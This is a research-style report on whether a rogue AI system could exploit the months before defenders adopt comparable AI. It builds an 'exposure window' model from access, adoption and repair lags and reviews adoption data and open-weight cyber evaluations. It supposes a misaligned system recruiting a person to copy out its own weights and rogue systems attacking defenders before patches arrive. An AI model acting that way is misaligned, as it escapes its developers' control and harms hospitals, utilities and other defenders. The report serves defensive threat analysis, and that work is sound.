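# How fast defenders acquire comparable AI, and whether a rogue system can outrun them

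## What would it mean for a rogue system to outrun its defenders?

Advanced AI models can search software for security flaws, write code that exploits or fixes them, and work through long tasks without supervision. Attackers and defenders can both use these abilities, sometimes through the same model. A rogue system is an AI system that pursues harmful ends, either against the wishes of the people responsible for it or on the orders of someone who means harm. Its defenders are everyone whose actions limit the harm, including software makers, companies, hospitals, utilities, governments and AI developers.

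A rogue system outruns its defenders when it can use a capability before they have protection against it in place. Whether this happens depends largely on when the capability first exists, when each party can use it, and how long protection takes to build and install. It also depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much effort defence takes relative to the attack it must stop. Some attacks take far more effort to stop than to launch, but even defenders who would win on equal terms can lose if their protection arrives too late.

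### Frontier and open-weight models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. A company can have a capability for some time before anyone outside can use it.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), classifies models by who can access their parameters, the learned numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A closed-weight model has private parameters, so users can reach it only through an interface the developer controls. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most come without the training data or the training pipeline (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

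The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model altogether. It permanently loses these controls if it publishes the parameters. Users can then remove the safety training, sometimes by fine-tuning on only a few harmful examples, and share the altered copy. A developer that keeps its model closed can still publish it later.

The open-release lag is the number of months between a closed frontier model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. The lag is measured at a fixed level, while the frontier keeps advancing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models this with developers of different budgets. As training becomes more efficient, the largest investor reaches a given capability first. Further gains bring that capability within a smaller budget, but by then they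 have taken the largest investor well past it. A smaller developer can therefore catch up with a past frontier while the largest investor holds a lasting capability lead. A capability lead is how much more one side's AI can do than the other's, stated in months of progress or as a ratio on a named measure.

### Misaligned and misused systems

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides the risks by who the adversary is. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who tells the system to do harm that its developer does not want. For example, a hacker might have it attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend. "Knowingly" is meant broadly here and includes biases that training has made instinctive. The categories can overlap, as when a misaligned system recruits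 a malicious person to help it copy its parameters out of the developer's computers.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, hold that misalignment and misuse are both potentially catastrophic, and that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of misuse. A system that reliably does what its operator wants will also do so for a bad operator.

The distinction between misaligned and misused systems matters for timing because a misaligned frontier model has its capabilities as soon as they exist, while a criminal outside the laboratory normally has to wait for them. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls that wait an "adaptation buffer" for defenders, but it explicitly excludes the risk of AI takeover from its argument.

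Whether a system is misaligned or misused only loosely predicts where it starts, though. An employee of the developer, or a spy agency that steals the parameters early, can misuse a frontier model almost from the start, while a misaligned open-weight model may have only capabilities that its defenders could have downloaded the same day. So the arithmetic depends on whether the threat is a rogue frontier system, which is usually imagined as misaligned but could be misused by an insider, or an outside attacker who depends on open release.

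### Three delays on the defenders' side

The access lag is the time between a capability first existing and a given party being able to use it. It varies by defender. A large software company may get a frontier model before the public does, while a small one waits for general release or for a version it can afford. The lag also varies by country. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* starts from the observation that companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and UK, or not at all.

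Defenders may be unable to use a model even when it is free to download. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives the example of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer published the parameters in July 2026, eleven days after announcing it. The developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which a small hospital could not manage. Safeguards can also prevent defensive use, as in July 2026, when commercial models refused to analyse the records of an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

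The next delay is the adoption lag, the time between being able to use a technology and using it in real work. An organisation has to find the money, connect the tool to its own data and systems, satisfy its lawyers and train people. A hospital has access to a frontier model but hasn't adopted it if its security team has a login but has never used the model on the hospital's own network.

The repair lag is the time from finding a weakness to having the fix in place where it is needed. (Time spent searching for the weakness falls between adoption and repair, and the arithmetic below counts it with adoption.) For software, according to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), defenders must detect the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then users must install it. The attacker needs only to detect the flaw, build an exploit and use it. Defenders spend time on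 testing that an attacker need not spend, because a bad patch can bring down a working system.

Installing a patch can be the slowest step in defending a system. In a series of credit card thefts in early 2000, the thieves used a flaw in Microsoft's web server, though a patch had been available for a year and a half (Schneier, 2000).

Repair in this sense includes patching software, but also fixes for biological weaknesses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. These fixes also take time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses the broader term "societal adaptation" for anything that reduces the harm expected once a given capability has spread to a given extent.

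### The exposure window

Schneier's essay also introduced the idea of a "window of exposure", which stays open from the moment a flaw exists until the vendor has issued a patch and users have installed it. He had single flaws in mind. The same idea works for a whole capability. The exposure window is then the period in which an attacker can use a capability against which defenders do not yet have protection. Counting in months from the date the capability first exists:

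exposure window = (defenders' access lag + adoption lag + repair lag) − attacker's access lag

The sum in brackets is the month when the defenders' protection is complete. If the result is zero or less, protection came first and the window never opened.

The numbers in this example are invented. At month 0, a laboratory's newest model gains the ability to break into a type of system that hospitals use. Some defenders get early access at month 1. They take 2 months to adopt the model and 5 more to fix the flaws it finds, so they are fully protected at month 8. An open-weight model matches the capability at month 6. A criminal who has to wait for that model has 8 − 6 = 2 months to attack before these defenders are fully protected, while a rogue frontier system that has had the capability since month 0 has all 8 months.

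Other defenders have no early access and depend on the open model. They start at month 6, need the same 2 and 5 months, and finish at month 13. Now suppose the open release comes at month 3 instead and everything else stays the same.

| Attacker | Defenders | Window, open release at month 6 | Window, open release at month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal waiting for open release | With early access | 2 months | 5 months |
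| Criminal waiting for open release | Dependent on open models | 7 months | 7 months |
| Rogue frontier system | With early access | 8 months | 8 months |
| Rogue frontier system | Dependent on open models | 13 months | 10 months |

Releasing an open model three months earlier cuts three months from the head start that some defenders have over criminals. It also means a rogue frontier system has three fewer months against unprepared users of open models. A long delay before open release therefore helps against misuse by outsiders, but it leaves many defenders more exposed to a rogue frontier system.

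When the criminal and the defender both wait for the open model, its release date drops out of the sum, leaving only the time for adoption and repair, which is 7 months in either column. Landolt and colleagues reach a similar result in a game-theoretic model. They find that the attacker still has the shorter path if both sides get the same AI model at once, while giving it to defenders first creates a protective gap.

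Tse and colleagues, who favour open release under conditions, argue that open weights give defenders direct access to the models, but that net risk falls only if defenders adapt faster than open models improve and faster than attackers gain access to them.

### When the attacker has another route

Commey's central point is that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get a comparable one, so a long lag helps only against criminals in that position. A well-funded group might steal the parameters, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a model released by a foreign rival. Its access lag is the time the fastest of these routes takes.

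Suppose, with the invented numbers again, that a group steals the model at month 2. It has 6 months against defenders with early access, whenever the open release comes. It has 11 months against those who rely on open models if the release comes at month 6, and 8 if it comes at month 3. The longer lag therefore doesn't help any defenders against this attacker, and it gives the attacker three more months against those who rely on open models.

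Real delays vary, and Commey treats them as random. Let selected defenders, who hold the model from the start, complete their protection at an average rate of μ per year, let attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, and let public release follow after τ years. If both waiting times are exponential (the chance of finishing in the next week is the same however long the wait has been), the probability that defenders finish before either event is

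μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In one of Commey's illustrations, μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, so protection takes two years on average and finding a substitute takes three months. A one-year head start then succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. Withholding the model from the public for ever would barely improve those odds, because they can't exceed one in nine. Faster repair would help more, as would making substitutes harder to get.

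The simple formula makes the window somewhat too long, because an attacker with a capable model still has to choose a target, get in and stay hidden, as Commey notes. It can also make the window too short, because protection is rarely complete on any one date. Some users never install a patch, so Schneier drew the end of his window as a slow decay.

Windows also overlap. If the frontier produced a new dangerous capability every 4 months (another invented figure) and protection against each took 8 months, a rogue system that kept pace with the frontier would always have about two windows open. A system that escaped with fixed parameters might gain no new capabilities, and defenders could eventually close all of its windows.

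### Which quantities have been measured

The open-release lag is among the better-measured lags. AISI has estimated it in months for hacking tasks, and the research group Epoch AI has done the same for general capability. Both estimates compare release dates, but the exposure window starts when the capability first exists. The estimates therefore leave out any time a developer had a closed model before releasing it, and a rogue frontier system could use that time.

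GovAI has also studied part of the defenders' access lag directly. It collected 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 to see how often the EU and the UK had to wait.

Most figures on AI adoption count users. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, including more than half the population in some countries but probably under a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures show how far use has spread by a given date, but not how long a water company, for example, took to start relying on a tool after getting it. Economists have measured adoption times for older technologies, such as electricity and computers. There is a partial record of repair times in software, where flaws and patches are dated.

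Nobody has measured the full exposure window for a given group of defenders. Commey lists six missing quantities. Three are terms of the window or combinations of its terms: the time sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route, the time and cost for different kinds of defenders to get one legally, and the time from having a model to having tested protection in place. The other three affect how much harm the window allows: the number of attackers whom only an open release would enable and the damage they would do, the extra defensive work that wider access would bring and its cost relative to attack, and how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defenders and how long an exemption takes.

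## How long do organisations take to adopt a general-purpose technology, AI included?

The adoption lag has the longest historical record of any term in the exposure window. Much of the research concerns general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computing, which keep improving for decades, have uses across most of the economy and work best alongside further inventions. Published lags range from two years to more than a century, in good part because studies counted different things as adoption.

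### The S-shaped curve

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches plotted the share of American corn land that farmers had planted with hybrid seed. The lines rose slowly, then steeply, and then levelled off. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), give the usual formula for this S shape, the logistic curve:

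Y(t) = δ₁ / (1 + e^(−(δ₂ + δ₃t)))

Y(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by time t. The ceiling, δ₁, is the share who will ever adopt. δ₂ shifts the curve earlier or later, and δ₃ sets its speed. Adoption grows fastest at half the ceiling, when t = −δ₂/δ₃. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/δ₃, or nearly nine years if δ₃ is 0.5 a year.

Economists have more than one explanation for the shape of the adoption curve. In some models, a large firm with skilled staff gains from a tool today, while a small one will gain only when the price has fallen. In others, firms learn from each other, and the tool spreads as more of them see it work. How to speed up a slow defender depends on which explanation applies. A cheaper or simpler product will help a small hospital held back by cost or lack of skills, but one held back by doubt needs to see the tool working at a similar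 hospital.

The logistic curve covers only the share of potential users who have adopted a technology and leaves out how heavily each of them uses it, which economists call the intensive margin. Measures that include intensity, such as computers or electricity per head, usually don't follow an S shape. They can also differ widely between countries. Vietnam, for example, did not reach the 1980 American level of personal computers per head until 1994.

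### When a technology reaches a country

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

"Adoption" means something narrower here than it does in the exposure window. It covers the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in the country, so it includes the access lag and the time the first users needed, but not the time later users took.

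Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies and 139 countries, adding mobile networks, solar and wind power and electric vehicles. Records of the first user in each country rarely exist, so they infer the arrival date from the shape of later growth. Simplified, their equation is

y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D)

where y is the logarithm of a country's use of the technology in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the lag before arrival. The last term climbs steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens. A country whose use is still climbing steeply probably got the technology recently, and the value of D that best fits the bend gives the date. β₁ moves the whole curve up or down, which is how the method separates late arrival from light use.

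| Technology | Year of invention | Countries | Mean lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 38 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 73 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 60 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 35 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 63 | 14 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 21 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 43 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 32 | 2 |
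| All 31 technologies | | | 41 |

Adoption lags are about 1.1 per cent shorter for each year later a technology was invented, which compounds to a cut of two-thirds over a century. But the data make the newest technologies seem to spread faster than they do. The lag for electric vehicles is measured from a General Motors prototype, while the lag for 4G is measured from a commercial launch in Norway. The 4G data also count people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone that can use it. And a technology from 2009 can't show a lag of 40 years, because countries that get it late aren't in the data yet.

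The estimates are also rough. Fink and colleagues discarded 43 per cent of their country-technology pairs because the result was imprecise or put the technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. Even among the 4G estimates they kept, at least a tenth put arrival before the 2009 launch.

Recent inventions don't always spread quickly. Solar power and electric vehicles, for example, needed factories and large falls in cost. AI services that run over the internet can spread across borders with much less. When ChatGPT launched, the United States accounted for more than 70 per cent of world traffic to generative AI, according to Fink and colleagues, and within a month its share was around 25 per cent. For a defender with an internet connection and permission to buy, the decades-long wait for a technology to reach the country has nearly disappeared. The organisation still needs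 time to adopt the technology, and country averages don't measure that time.

### Why factories took four decades to electrify

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery the next year, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). By 1889 electric motors accounted for about 15,000 of the nearly 6 million horsepower driving machinery in American factories. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) puts the electric share at under 5 per cent in 1899. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that it had just passed half in 1919 and was close to 80 per cent in 1929.

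The delay was largely due to the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. The shafts and belts ran all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire plant.

The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed little else. In the 1890s a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, put its new motors in the basement, beside the steam engines they replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but production inside went on as before. A few older plants kept using motors to drive shafts and belts in this way until the 1960s.

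Engineers then tried giving each group of machines a motor and a short shaft. The larger change came in the 1920s, when firms put a motor on each machine. Owners could then build factories on one storey, because they no longer needed to stack floors around an engine or make walls strong enough to carry heavy shafts. They could also arrange machines in the order of the work and change one department's layout without stopping the others.

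Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital combined grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright attribute only part of this acceleration to electricity, because mass immigration from Europe had ended, wages had jumped, and manufacturers were reorganising their workforces at the same time.

Owners had good reason to wait, because their steam plants still worked and scrapping them early would have lost money. Cheap electricity from large regional power stations also became widely available only after about 1914, partly because political changes had freed the utilities from regulation by individual towns.

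A security team that adds an AI model to an unchanged process is in much the same position as the Taftville mill. If one person still has to read every finding and book a meeting to approve every change, faster analysis mostly lengthens the queue. A survey would still count the team as an adopter.

Latecomers may need less time. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, well after the United States had developed large regional networks. By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright attribute this to a follower's ability to adopt a mature technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. A small company could similarly buy a finished security product that a large one spent years learning to build.

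Economists often use electrification to predict how computers or AI will spread. David and Wright found that computers had spread about as far through the American economy by the late 1980s as electrification had through its factories around 1900, but they warned against assuming that computers would follow the rest of the same path. The speed of diffusion depends on decisions that firms and governments have yet to make. The history of electrification explains what a slow adopter might be waiting for, but not how many years AI will take to spread.

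### Cloud computing, where the equipment was no obstacle

Cloud computing is a closer comparison, because an adopter doesn't have to rebuild a factory. A firm rents computing power over the internet, pays for what it uses, and can have a new virtual machine running within seconds. Amazon opened its storage and computing services to outside customers in 2006.

*Cloudy with a chance of disruption*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, describes work by Nicholas Bloom and Nicolas Pierri on more than a million American firms. The share using the cloud rose from 0.3 per cent in 2010 to 7 per cent in 2016, growing by about 70 per cent a year. Firms with fewer than 25 employees had adoption rates of 10 to 15 per cent, against 5 to 10 per cent for those with 500 or more, and firms of around 100 employees had the lowest rates. Large and old firms had been the first to adopt personal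 computers and e-commerce. The pattern probably reversed because the cloud spares small firms the fixed cost of servers and the staff to run them.

A Census Bureau survey covering 2017 produced a much larger figure. *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* (Zolas, Kroff and colleagues, 2020) reports that 78 per cent of firms with any IT function bought at least one cloud service. The figure falls to 54 per cent without the estimated answers for firms that skipped the question or didn't know.

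Cloud use can't have risen from 7 per cent to 54 or 78 per cent in a year. The sources measure different things, and the Census question was broad enough to include firms that only paid for online billing. The early lead of small firms is also less clear in the Census data. The largest firms were the most likely to use the cloud, and among the smallest firms, young ones were much more likely to use it than old ones.

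Some use of cloud services was therefore common about a decade after the first ones appeared, but only about a quarter of firms reported buying them for all their IT functions.

Learning to use the cloud well took longer still. In *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies*, Brand, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied over a billion virtual machines rented by nearly 100,000 firms. They measured how much of the computing each firm rented was wasted because machines sat idle or were larger than the work required. New users were about 33 per cent more efficient after a year and 44 per cent more efficient after four, but did not improve after that.

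Experience also spread poorly inside firms. When a firm with years of cloud use moved another division onto the cloud, that division started well below the firm's usual efficiency and had to learn for itself. A bank's security team may likewise be only starting to use AI even if the bank's software engineers use it every day.

Waste is an imperfect proxy for what a defender needs, since a security team could rent far too many machines and still find the flaws in its systems in time. But the study does show that adoption lags even when a technology is delivered instantly and requires no new equipment.

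### How far AI has spread among firms

Using the same Census Bureau survey, McElheran, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AI Adoption in America* that fewer than 6 per cent of firms used any of five AI-related technologies, such as machine learning or voice recognition, though most very large firms used at least one.

Since September 2023 the Bureau has asked about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. At first it asked whether the business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 per cent said yes in that first month. By September 2025 the figure was 10 per cent.

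In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover AI in any business function. A bakery that used AI only to write advertisements or sort its accounts could now answer yes. The share of firms using AI was 17.3 per cent under the new question, as the think tank EIG notes. Most of the jump from 10 per cent therefore reflects the new wording, and a chart that joins the two series exaggerates the growth in adoption.

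On the new question, between 17 and 20 per cent of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The figure was 37 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees and under 20 per cent for those with four or fewer. By industry, it was about 14 per cent in retail, 34 per cent in finance and insurance, and 40 per cent in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. Use grew among firms with 20 or more employees but hardly changed among smaller ones.

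Later surveys show further growth. In the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 24.6 per cent of all firms used AI, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. That is slightly more than firms had predicted in the spring, when 20 to 23 per cent expected to be using AI within six months. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), in which the software developer Simon Willison charts the 22 October release, shows 40.7 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees, averaged over six surveys.

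Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census survey with one of individual workers and one of business executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, adds a version of the Census Bureau's figure that weights firms by number of employees.

| Measure | Period | Share | Reported by |
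|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any function | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers using generative AI for work | Nov 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Workers using it for work every day | Nov 2025 | 12% | Allen |
| Workforce at firms using language models, according to executives | Nov 2025 | 54% | Allen |
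| Workforce at firms using any AI, according to executives | Nov 2025 | 78% | Allen |

Allen attributes most of the spread to differences in who and what each survey counts. Firms with 250 or more employees make up under 1 per cent of American firms but employ 56 per cent of the workforce, so a survey that counts employees gives them far more weight. The Census paper suggests that this is only part of the explanation, because weighting by employment raises the Bureau's figure from 18 to 32 per cent, less than a quarter of the way to the executives' 78. Differences in question wording and in who responds must account for much of the rest. Executives may know about projects that the person filling in a Census form does not, and may also feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI.

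By September 2026, more than half of businesses paid for an AI product, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The data apparently come from Ramp, a payment card and spending software company whose customers are not representative of American firms.

Depth of use lags behind adoption, as it did with the cloud. In the Census paper, 57 per cent of the firms that used AI had it in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of firms used AI, the executives themselves averaged an hour and a half a week with it. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

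### From shares to years

These surveys set a lower limit on how long firms take to adopt AI once they can, although none of them asked this directly. ChatGPT was released to the public at the end of November 2022. Nearly four years later, fewer than half of firms used AI by the Census measure, even among those with 250 or more employees. Measured from ChatGPT's release, the median firm's adoption lag is therefore already more than three years and ten months. The executives' answers suggest faster adoption, since by their account more than half the workforce was at a firm using language models within three years.

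Measuring from 2022 can make firms look slower to adopt AI than they were, though. Models that year could do much less than those in 2026, and a company that saw no use for a chatbot may have adopted an AI agent soon after agents became useful.

The logistic curve gives a rough idea of how long the rest of adoption might take. The share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 to 10 per cent in two years on the old question, and from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent in about eleven months on the new one. If every firm will eventually adopt, both rises imply a speed δ₃ of about 0.5 a year. At that speed, half of all firms would use AI around the end of 2028, and nine-tenths in 2033. But if only half of firms will ever adopt, the new series is already at its midpoint and growth is about to slow. We can't tell from two readings which ceiling is right, and a marked improvement in the technology would change the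 speed.

### Government, hospitals and utilities

In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, compared the lists of AI uses published by 11 federal agencies. The listed uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and those involving generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Officials told the auditors that they had trouble complying with existing federal policies, finding enough technical staff and money, and keeping their own rules on AI use up to date.

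These lists count projects, so a tool that two people are trying out can count as much as one that a whole agency relies on. They show fast growth from a low base, but not how much of the government's work AI does. Price was not the main obstacle for long. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year.

In health care and social assistance, Kent Applied shows AI use rising from 18.1 per cent of businesses in November 2025 to 27.6 per cent by early October 2026, slightly above the average for all firms. Most of these businesses are small, and they include dentists and nurseries. Hospitals are well ahead. The US health department's office for health IT reported that 71 per cent of non-federal acute-care hospitals had predictive AI built into their patient record systems in 2024, up from 66 per cent the year before. Small, rural and independent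 hospitals were less likely to have it.

That predictive AI estimates outcomes such as a patient's risk of returning to hospital, and it often comes from the vendor of the records software. A hospital can have it without having staff who know how to use a frontier model to search the hospital's network for weaknesses. Still, it suggests that hospitals could adopt that capability quickly if a supplier added it to a product they already run.

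Cloud use provides indirect evidence about technology adoption by utilities. Zolas and colleagues grouped utilities with agriculture and mining, and that group had among the lowest rates of cloud use in 2017. The figure combines all three sectors, so it can't show how utilities compare with the other two.

### Will institutions hold AI to the old speed?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish three steps, which are progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. A sudden advance in methods doesn't make the later steps equally sudden, because they depend on habits, training, law and the structure of organisations.

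They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in development, but in use it missed about two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made. A hospital with that experience has reason to test the next tool for a long time, and regulators may insist on it.

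Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI is spreading as fast as user counts suggest. In an early survey, about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The later surveys of firms fit this pattern of wide but shallow use, although by the end of 2025 daily use at work was growing about as fast as overall use.

One argument that AI will be adopted faster is that organisations have to buy little to use it. To electrify, a factory owner needed motors, wiring and eventually a new building, while a firm that uses a hosted AI model needs an account and the computers it already has. Unlike an electric motor, AI can also do some of the work of installing itself. An AI agent can read a company's old code, write the software that connects a new tool to it, test the result and explain it to the staff.

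In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that joins a company much as a new employee does. Earlier models need a lot of tedious integration work before they are very useful. Companies might skip most of that work by waiting for an agent that can use their existing software, and adoption could then rise suddenly.

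The disagreement depends on which task takes the most time. If adoption is slow because nobody has connected the tool to the company's systems, capable agents should shorten the lag greatly. They can do less where a hospital is waiting for a regulator, a union or an insurer, or wants to see a year of results. The history of cloud computing partly supports both sides. Firms had no equipment to replace, so they adopted the cloud far faster than factories adopted electric motors, but they still needed years to use it well. They learned without AI agents to help, so the four years that Brand and colleagues measured may overstate how long AI will take.

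The more the adoption lag depends on institutions, the more it slows defenders alone. Procurement rules and safety reviews slow a hospital down, but a criminal gang or a misaligned system doesn't have to follow them. This complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's view that slow diffusion gives society time to adjust.

### The defenders who matter most

About 57 per cent of American firms have fewer than five employees, so the Census average mostly describes very small businesses. A few companies that write operating systems, browsers and cloud software would matter more to a rogue system trying to enter many networks at once, because a flaw in their software exposes all their customers. If such a company finds and fixes the flaw first, customers who install the fix can be protected without having adopted AI themselves.

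Those companies are probably far ahead of the average. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that between 50 and 60 per cent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI. That group is still too broad to describe a software maker with early access to frontier models, and an AI developer can start using its own model as soon as it works.

Smaller defenders can also benefit from AI sooner by relying on larger ones that adopt it faster. In 2017, firms bought cloud services most often for security and billing. If a small clinic pays a specialist to guard its network, only the specialist needs to adopt AI, and the clinic can still answer "no" to the Census survey's question about AI use.

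The average can also make defenders look better prepared than they are. Of the firms in the Census paper that used AI, 41 per cent used it in their IT function, or about 7 per cent of all firms, and security is only part of IT. A water company that uses AI only to write press releases counts as an adopter, even though this does not make its control systems safer. Such companies matter more if an attacker needs to get past only the weakest defender rather than the strongest.

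In the previous section's invented example, defenders took two months to adopt a new model. That is plausible for a software maker with early access whose security team already uses the previous model and only has to replace it. For an organisation starting from nothing, a year or more is a safer assumption, given the surveys and the history of cloud adoption. Assuming twelve months instead of two would add ten months to the exposure window, whatever the open-release lag.

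## How soon do frontier AI capabilities reach open release?

Criminals and defenders with no other access to a frontier capability have to wait until an open-weight model matches it. Estimates of this wait made in 2026 range from two to ten months, far less than the years that organisations take to adopt AI.

For each estimate, a tester scores an open-weight model on a set of tasks, finds the first closed model that did as well, and counts the months between the two release dates.

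### A worked example from hacking tests

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of the lag in hacking ability. The strongest open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June.

Part of the test was 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. The easiest suit a technical person with little security experience, and the eight hardest require a security expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 overall and at each of the four difficulty levels. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, a little over four months before 16 June.

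The other part used simulated computer networks, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which dates from 24 November 2025, so the lag here was almost seven months.

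AISI gives the longer figure less weight because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan.

AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to have narrowed. But GLM-5.2 had caught up only with the frontier models of the previous winter. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Nobody could measure the lag behind these two models until an open model matched them.

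Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview within months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that Mythos Preview was the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, and that GLM-5.3 is also strong at this. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, a lag of four to five months.

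### Estimates from other testers

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability as equal to Opus 4.6's, which agrees with AISI's shorter figure. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

CAISI combines results from many tests using item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. A 400-point lead on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it about 91% of the time.

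Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index of general capability. On that index, open models were an average of four months behind the frontier from January to May 2026. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 leads the open models on Epoch AI's separate index for hacking.

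Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on the length of tasks that models complete in half of attempts, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the software developer and author Sebastian Raschka uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and reports one of the shortest lags, for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. The longest lags come from a comparison across 17 benchmarks, eight with private questions and nine with public ones.

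| Measure | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | July 2026 | almost 7 months |
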